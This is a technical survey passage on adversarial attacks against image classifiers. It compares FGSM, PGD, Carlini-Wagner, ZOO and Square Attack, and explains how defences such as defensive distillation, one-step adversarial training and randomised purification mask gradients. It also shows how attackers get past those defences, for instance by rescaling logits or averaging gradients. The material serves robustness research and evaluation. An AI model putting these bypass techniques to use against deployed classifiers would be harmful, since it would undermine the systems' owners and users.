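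BiT-M-R101x3 kept 85.2% accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 but only 1.2% on CIFAR-100, with the same budget and image size. Mahmood and colleagues describe the trends on the two datasets as extremely similar, which is true of the other seven networks they tested on them but not of this one. The drop could be a quirk of one trained network or a mistake in the table. Either way, a single network is a weak basis for a claim about its family.

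They also ran Carlini-Wagner, which reduced every network's accuracy to 0.0%. They describe the usual binary search for $c$, but their settings list a confidence of 50 and only 30 steps. At that confidence, the attack aims well past the decision boundary, so the result can't show how small a perturbation it needs on transformers.

Zarras et al. compared a fully connected network, LeNet, a simple convolutional network, MobileNetV2 and VGG11, and found that simpler designs sometimes held up better than complex ones. In Mahmood et al.'s FGSM results, the more complex models mostly held up better, so complexity is a poor predictor of robustness. Djilani et al. found that among ImageNet models with the same type of defence, architecture and size made little difference to attacks that had no access to the model's parameters.

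Seeing only the predicted labels doesn't weaken an attack much on these networks. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests, RayS, a label-only attack, reduced every individual model's accuracy to 30% or less with 10,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, it beat FGSM on every transformer and BiT model, even though FGSM has the exact gradient.

The architecture matters more to an attacker who relies on a substitute model. Mahmood and colleagues made adversarial examples on one network, tried them on another, and kept the best result from FGSM, PGD and the momentum iterative attack. Examples made on BiT-M-R50x1 fooled ViT-L-16 on only 5.7% of CIFAR-10 images, 15.5% of CIFAR-100 images and 11.8% of ImageNet images. Examples made on ViT-L-16 fooled BiT-M-R50x1 on 42.5%, 47.6% and 34.3%, respectively. Examples usually transferred much better between networks of the same family, so a substitute attack can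 look strong or nearly useless depending on whether the attacker guessed the target's family correctly.

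## How defences and gradient masking reverse the ranking

Attacks with many steps nearly always beat FGSM on undefended neural networks, but defences can reverse that order. Some defences move adversarial examples farther from the original image. Others leave them in place but distort the gradient that attacks use to find them, which is called gradient masking. A failed attack alone doesn't show which has happened.

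### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and others proposed defensive distillation, which trains two networks of the same design. Both divide the logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax.

1. Train the first network in the usual way, but with the logits divided by $T$.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for every training image, such as 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
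3. Train the second network to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing its logits by $T$.
4. Classify new images with the second network and a temperature of 1.

Training makes the second network's logits about $T$ times larger to cancel the division by $T$, and they stay that large when the division is removed at test time. With $T = 100$, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. With logits this large, every probability except the largest usually rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then rounds to zero too, so FGSM returns the original image.

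In the defence's original MNIST tests, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 cut the success rate of the attack used from 91% to 24%, and raising it to 100 cut the rate to 0.5%. The Carlini-Wagner attack later succeeded on every image. The table shows its mean perturbation sizes for random targets.

| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
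| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value as a defence. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the perturbations had to be about 80% larger than for an undistilled model. They were still tiny, with an L2 norm of 0.60, which is a typical change of less than three grey levels per value.

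The Carlini-Wagner attack still works because its hinge uses the logits directly. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes the margin and its slope 100 times larger, and the search for $c$ compensates by finding a smaller value. In the earlier example, this raises the margin from 2 to 200 and the slope from 4 to 400, so the minimum $c$ falls from 0.25 to 0.0025.

Other attacks need only a small change to work against defensive distillation. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the distilled network's logits by 100 before the softmax, which restores the gradient without changing any predicted label. This change and two smaller ones raised the success rate of an attack that alters a few pixels at a time from 0.45% to 96.4% on MNIST. The same modified attack reached only 86% on a network without distillation.

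Using the logits isn't enough for an attack to succeed. The few-pixel attack in its original form used them but failed because it gave every class's logit equal weight. A rise from −100 to −90 in a class with no chance of winning could outweigh a useful change in the leading classes. Carlini and Wagner also report that distillation still resists FGSM after the division by 100. They have no explanation for this, but it means rounding can't be the only thing that stops FGSM here.

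### What the same rounding does to ZOO

ZOO uses the Carlini-Wagner objective but has access only to the model's output probabilities, so it calculates the gap between two logits from the logarithms of their probabilities. When one class dominates, another class whose logit is lower by $G$ has a probability of about $e^{-G}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, that probability rounds to zero once $G$ exceeds roughly 103.

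Multiplying the cat photograph's logits by 100 gives a gap of 200, well past that limit, so ZOO gets an infinite loss and no usable slope. Adding a constant such as $10^{-30}$ to each probability avoids the infinity, but the logarithm then stays at −69 whichever way ZOO changes the pixel, so the estimated slope is zero.

ZOO should still work against a distilled network on images whose logit gap is below 103. The network's logits add up to 482 on average over ten classes, so some images will probably fall on each side of that limit. An untargeted attack is more likely to succeed than a targeted one because it needs only the runner-up's probability. If the classifier computed and reported its probabilities in 64 bits, ZOO could work with gaps up to about 744, but the classifier's owner chooses the precision. Rounding probabilities to four decimal places hides any class with a gap above about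 10, so a service that does this could stop ZOO even if its network is undefended.

Scaling up the logits by a constant factor doesn't weaken label-only attacks such as the Boundary Attack, because the labels stay the same. Carlini-Wagner and ZOO, which were nearly tied on ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, can therefore end up far apart in the ranking, with an attack that had looked weaker between them.

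### Why training on FGSM examples can backfire

Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss low even on the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Finding the worst perturbation takes a lot of computation, so adversarial training can use FGSM's perturbation instead. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) points out that the network can then lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by changing its own gradient so that FGSM produces harmless perturbations.

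Training can also mislead FGSM by reversing the slope close to the original image, as an example with one pixel shows. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and falls by 10 for each unit that the pixel rises, so a budget of 0.1 is enough to fool the network. Training then reverses the slope within 0.001 of the pixel's original value and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. FGSM follows the reversed slope and lowers the pixel by 0.1, which raises the margin to 1.48 and makes the correct label safer. Raising the pixel by 0.1 would still fool the network, because the margin would fall to −0.48.

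PGD's random start falls outside the reversed region 99 times in 100, and PGD then reaches the error. BIM starts at the original value and can get stuck. With steps of 0.02, it moves down to −0.02, where the slope is no longer reversed, then returns to 0 and repeats the cycle.

Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of damage in two ImageNet networks trained on one-step examples. The attacks moved each image towards its least likely class, changing each pixel value by at most 16/256, and any wrong label counted as an error. The table shows error rates on 10,000 images, including those the networks misclassified without an attack.

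| Attack | Inception-v3, undefended | Inception-v3, one-step training | Inception-ResNet-v2, undefended | Inception-ResNet-v2, one-step training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| One step computed on Inception-v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random half step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

On undefended Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, an attack that uses the network's own gradient is more effective than one transferred from Inception-v4, but adversarial training on one-step attacks reverses this order. On the trained Inception-v3, a random half step followed by a gradient step is also more effective than two gradient steps, though two gradient steps remain more effective on the trained Inception-ResNet-v2.

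Distillation makes the gradient vanish, but here its average length on Inception-v3 rose from 0.10 to 0.17 after training. However, the cosine similarity between the one-step and many-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so the gradient had become a poor guide to the direction that a many-step attack finds.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an Inception-v3 network on FGSM examples. The network classified 76.6% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly and did better under FGSM attack, with 86.2% to 88.7% correct at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255.

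An adversarially trained network can classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, an effect that "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" calls label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, so the pattern of raised and lowered pixels contains a clue to that label, and the network can learn to use it. The paper reports that the effect disappears when the attack doesn't use the true label, and it advises testers to use the network's own prediction instead. The older adversarially trained MNIST classifier leaked only 79 of 10,000 labels, too few for anyone to have noticed.

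*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same rise in accuracy when the attack never sees the true label. It attributes the rise to the gradient step from the original image, which can lower the loss when the perturbation budget is small. This happens in the one-pixel example without any leaked label. Both mechanisms may operate, but the leaked label can't fully explain the rise.

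One-step adversarial training can still fail against many-step attacks even when it avoids using the true label. Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on single steps towards the least likely class. At a perturbation size of 16/255, its accuracy was 73.9% under the same one-step attack but 1.5% under the many-step version. An undefended network scored 0.7% under the many-step attack, so the training gave almost no protection against it.

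Mądry and colleagues found the most extreme case on CIFAR-10. Their wide network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 90.3% of ordinary images, 95.1% of FGSM images and 0.0% of images made with seven steps of PGD. FGSM images computed on an ordinarily trained network reduced the FGSM-trained network's accuracy to 53.7%, so FGSM worked far better for an attacker without access to that network's gradient than for one with access.

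### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can begin suddenly during FGSM training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked a CIFAR-10 network trained this way and found that FGSM and PGD raised its loss by similar amounts at first. Once the network began to mask its gradient, the two losses diverged widely. With PGD training, they stayed close throughout.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the collapse "catastrophic overfitting" and showed that a random start often prevents it. They trained CIFAR-10 networks to resist perturbations of up to 8/255 and tested them using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

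| Examples used in training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two networks that fail completely classify unaltered images as accurately as the others, so measuring ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal the failure. Wong and colleagues suggest that the failed networks overfitted to a narrow set of perturbations, in which nearly every pixel is changed by the maximum amount allowed.

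*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation. A random start followed by a limited step gives a shorter perturbation on average, and the gradient is more accurate over a shorter distance. The perturbation sizes are consistent with the table. After a uniform random start and clipping, a step of 8/255 gives a root-mean-square change of about 82% of the budget, and a step of 10/255 gives 89%. A step of 16/255 always reaches the edge of the budget, as does FGSM from the original image.

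Another result suggests that variety matters as well as length. Tramèr and colleagues also trained an MNIST network on one-step examples with a random start, but their version changed each value by either nothing or the full budget, a root-mean-square change of only 71% of the budget. The network kept more than 90% accuracy on such examples but 18.0% under PGD. This doesn't refute the length explanation, because the dataset and budget differ from those of Wong and colleagues.

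Adding a random start to FGSM training doesn't fully prevent the collapse in robustness. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th. At the larger perturbation budget of 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* measured 22.24% accuracy under PGD after training with random-start FGSM and 30.65% after training with PGD.

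### Training on PGD examples

Mądry and colleagues trained their networks against PGD, which is much less likely to fail because of a small local change in the gradient. The table gives accuracy under several attacks. In the table, "CW loss" means PGD maximising the Carlini-Wagner loss within the perturbation budget, not the Carlini-Wagner attack's usual search for the smallest perturbation.

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
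|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, one run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, 100 steps and 20 restarts | 89.3% | Not tested |
| PGD with the CW loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |

PGD again ranks ahead of FGSM on both datasets, but by less than on undefended networks. With ordinary training, the same wide CIFAR-10 network kept 32.7% accuracy under FGSM and 3.5% under 20-step PGD. Adversarial training cut this gap from 29 percentage points to 10. It makes the loss closer to linear within the perturbation budget, so FGSM's single step comes closer to matching PGD.

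Compared with the strongest attack on each dataset, FGSM was weaker on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The strongest MNIST attack lowered accuracy by 9.5 points and FGSM lowered it by 3.2, about a third as much. On CIFAR-10, FGSM caused three quarters of the strongest attack's drop. Percentage-point gaps suggest the opposite, because FGSM trailed a single PGD run by 2.4 points on MNIST and 10.3 on CIFAR-10. Part of the difference between the datasets comes from the strongest MNIST attack's 20 restarts, which the CIFAR-10 test lacked, but a single 40-step PGD run on MNIST still caused a 75% larger drop than FGSM.

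PGD with the CW loss is about a percentage point less effective than ordinary PGD in both columns. That gap is too small to rank the two losses, given that the CIFAR-10 runs used different numbers of steps.

### Robust in one norm, masked in another

Mądry and colleagues found that only three of the 32 filters in the first layer of their MNIST network had any effect, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. With the ReLU that follows, such a filter passes on only the amount by which a pixel's brightness exceeds a threshold.

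Suppose the threshold is 0.5. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't push a black pixel past it, so no change to that pixel within the budget has any effect, and the robustness is real. An L2 attacker has no separate limit on each pixel, and a budget of 2.5 is enough to turn six black pixels fully white. But the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so the attacker can't use it to find those six.

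The network seemed to keep good accuracy under PGD even at an L2 limit of 4.5, and Mądry and colleagues took this as resistance. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* that it was highly susceptible to L2 perturbations. Andriushchenko and colleagues later reduced its accuracy almost to zero at a limit of 2.5 with one run of Square Attack. Gradient masking probably also explains why the Carlini-Wagner attack stopped so far from the minimum perturbation on this network in Brendel's tests.

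The thresholds work well on MNIST because most of its pixels are close to black or white. Tramèr and colleagues count over 80% of them at exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding the pixels before passing them to an ordinary network kept its error to at most 11.4% under an iterative attack at 0.3, about as good as adversarial training. When they first rotated each digit by 20 degrees, the same attack reduced both their rounding network and Mądry's to 65% accuracy. Thresholds alone aren't enough, since PGD fooled a network on every test image when Mądry and colleagues built such filters into it by hand, without adversarial training.

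### When attacks without gradients win

Square Attack can also beat white-box attacks when changes are measured in the L-infinity norm, the kind of change these MNIST networks were trained to resist. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on the original and altered images. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a TRADES network on MNIST to 92.58%, lower than any white-box attack had managed. They allowed up to a million queries per image, in 50 runs of 20,000. Earlier white-box tests had therefore missed some adversarial examples, but the network does resist most attacks at that budget.

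On networks trained with logit pairing and logit squeezing, Square Attack was competitive with PGD run with 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The loss surfaces of these networks have many separate peaks, and Square Attack can jump between them by changing large square patches of the image.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used SPSA, a method related to NES, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. SPSA nudges every pixel value up or down at random by the same amount and compares the classifier's scores. They reduced the accuracy of several published defences to near zero with attacks of this kind.

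ZOO doesn't automatically share this advantage. In the one-pixel example with the reversed slope, probes 0.0001 on either side of the original value stay within 0.001 of it, so ZOO accurately estimates the misleading slope. Probes 0.05 on either side would recover the useful one. The distance between probes therefore matters more than access to the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues suggest fixing this by taking a random step first and estimating the gradient from there.

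### Signs of a faulty test

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list results that should make a tester suspicious:

- One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradient beat attacks that have it.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
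- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Each result conflicts with what a competent attack should achieve. A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so if a black-box attack succeeds more often, the white-box attack missed adversarial examples that it could have found. An iterative attack should likewise do at least as well as a single-step attack, because many small steps can reproduce one large step within the same budget.

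A reversed ranking indicates a bad test, but the cause may be more ordinary than gradient masking. PGD can do worse than FGSM because its steps are too short to reach the edge of the perturbation budget. A black-box attack may outperform PGD because it had a million queries and PGD had one short run. In both cases, evaluators should fix the white-box attack and repeat the comparison.

Attacks can rank in the expected order even when a model masks its gradients. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples, PGD is far stronger than FGSM, as expected. One-step attacks that use the network's own gradient would not reveal the problem, because adding a random start before FGSM left accuracy at 95.0%, almost the same as with plain FGSM. Among one-step attacks, only adversarial images made on another network would reveal it. On decision trees, FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner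 and ZOO all fail, so their ranking shows no sign of a problem.

A network can also stop masking its gradient without becoming robust. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks partly on adversarial examples from other, fixed networks, so that the network in training couldn't weaken those examples by changing its own gradient. Two gradient steps then fooled the trained networks more often than a random half step followed by one gradient step, as expected without gradient masking, but white-box error rates under these attacks stayed about as high as before.

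### Several attacks in one test

AutoAttack applies the rule by including Square Attack, which still works when the gradient is useless, among its four attacks. Croce and Hein give Square Attack 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Taking the worst case over several attacks matters even when none is much stronger than the rest. Suppose two attacks each leave 50 of 100 images correctly classified, but only 40 images survive both. Robust accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but at most 40% when the two are combined. The drawback of AutoAttack's fixed settings is that nobody adapts them to an unusual defence.

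### A masked gradient from 2026

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with reinforcement learning. During training, the network picks a label according to its own predicted probabilities half the time and uniformly at random from all labels the other half, and it receives a reward of 1 if the label is right. Under PGD with 250 steps and an L2 budget of 7.0, a six-layer CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy, compared with 5.00% after ordinary training.

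Their other tests show that most of this robustness is an illusion. Adversarial images made on the ordinary network reduced the reward-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%, nearly 50 points lower than a white-box attack did. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, the reward-trained network kept 11.96% accuracy and the ordinary one 11.6%. Those figures probably show the accuracy left after all of AutoAttack, because the FAB column repeats the Auto-PGD results exactly, as it would if each attack ran only on the images that the previous one failed to fool. Under either interpretation, the reward-trained network has almost no advantage.

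The L-infinity results contradict the 55.77% accuracy even more directly. PGD at 16/255 reduced the reward-trained network's accuracy to 4.18%. Changing each of the 3,072 values by at most 16/255 gives an L2 norm of at most 3.48, so those adversarial examples also fall well within the L2 budget of 7.0. If Zou and colleagues used the same trained network in both tests, its true accuracy at that budget is at most 4.18%, and the L2 attack failed to find adversarial examples for more than half of the test images even though they exist.

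That attack was also too weak on ordinary networks. It left an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 with 46.08% accuracy and a pretrained one with 67.61%. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, but the attack's weakness is the likelier cause, because Auto-PGD reduced every ResNet that Mahmood and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% accuracy. It did so with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, which allows an L2 norm of only about 1.7.

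Zou and colleagues accept that their training mainly disrupts the search for adversarial examples without removing them. During the attack, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about −0.2 on the reward-trained network, compared with 0.8 on the ordinary one, so each PGD step tended to partly undo the previous one. They also cite small gradients as a cause, but L2 PGD divides each gradient by its length, so small gradients don't shorten its steps.

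Combining the rewards with adversarial training gave a more believable gain. That network kept 32.41% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training without the rewards. Unlike the apparent gain under PGD, this one held up against attacks that don't use the gradient.

### Defences that change from query to query

A randomised defence might add noise to the image or resize it by a random amount before each classification. The gradient then differs every time. An attack that uses one gradient per step partly fits its perturbation to a random choice that the defence will not make again. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner average the gradient over many random draws:

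$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(\theta, t_k(x), y)$$

where $t_k$ is the random change in draw $k$. The random part of the error shrinks with $\sqrt{n}$, and each step costs $n$ times as much.

Randomness does far more harm to ZOO. Suppose it shifts the gap between two log-probabilities by about 0.1 from one query to the next. ZOO subtracts two such results and divides by 0.0002, so the error in the slope is around 700. Averaging would take about 500,000 pairs of queries to reduce that error to 1 for a single pixel value. Using probes farther apart would reduce the error, because the noise is then divided by a larger number.

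Diffusion-based defences add noise to the image and then remove it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. This is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation along with the noise. The output is random, and a white-box attacker must compute the gradient through many denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. Attacks that approximate the gradient to save memory can make the defence look stronger than it is.

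*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found that PGD with averaged gradients was a stronger test of diffusion-based purification than AutoAttack. This reverses their usual order, because AutoAttack's standard version assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same image. For this reason, RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended models mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack, generally excludes models with random outputs. It also excludes models with zero gradients.
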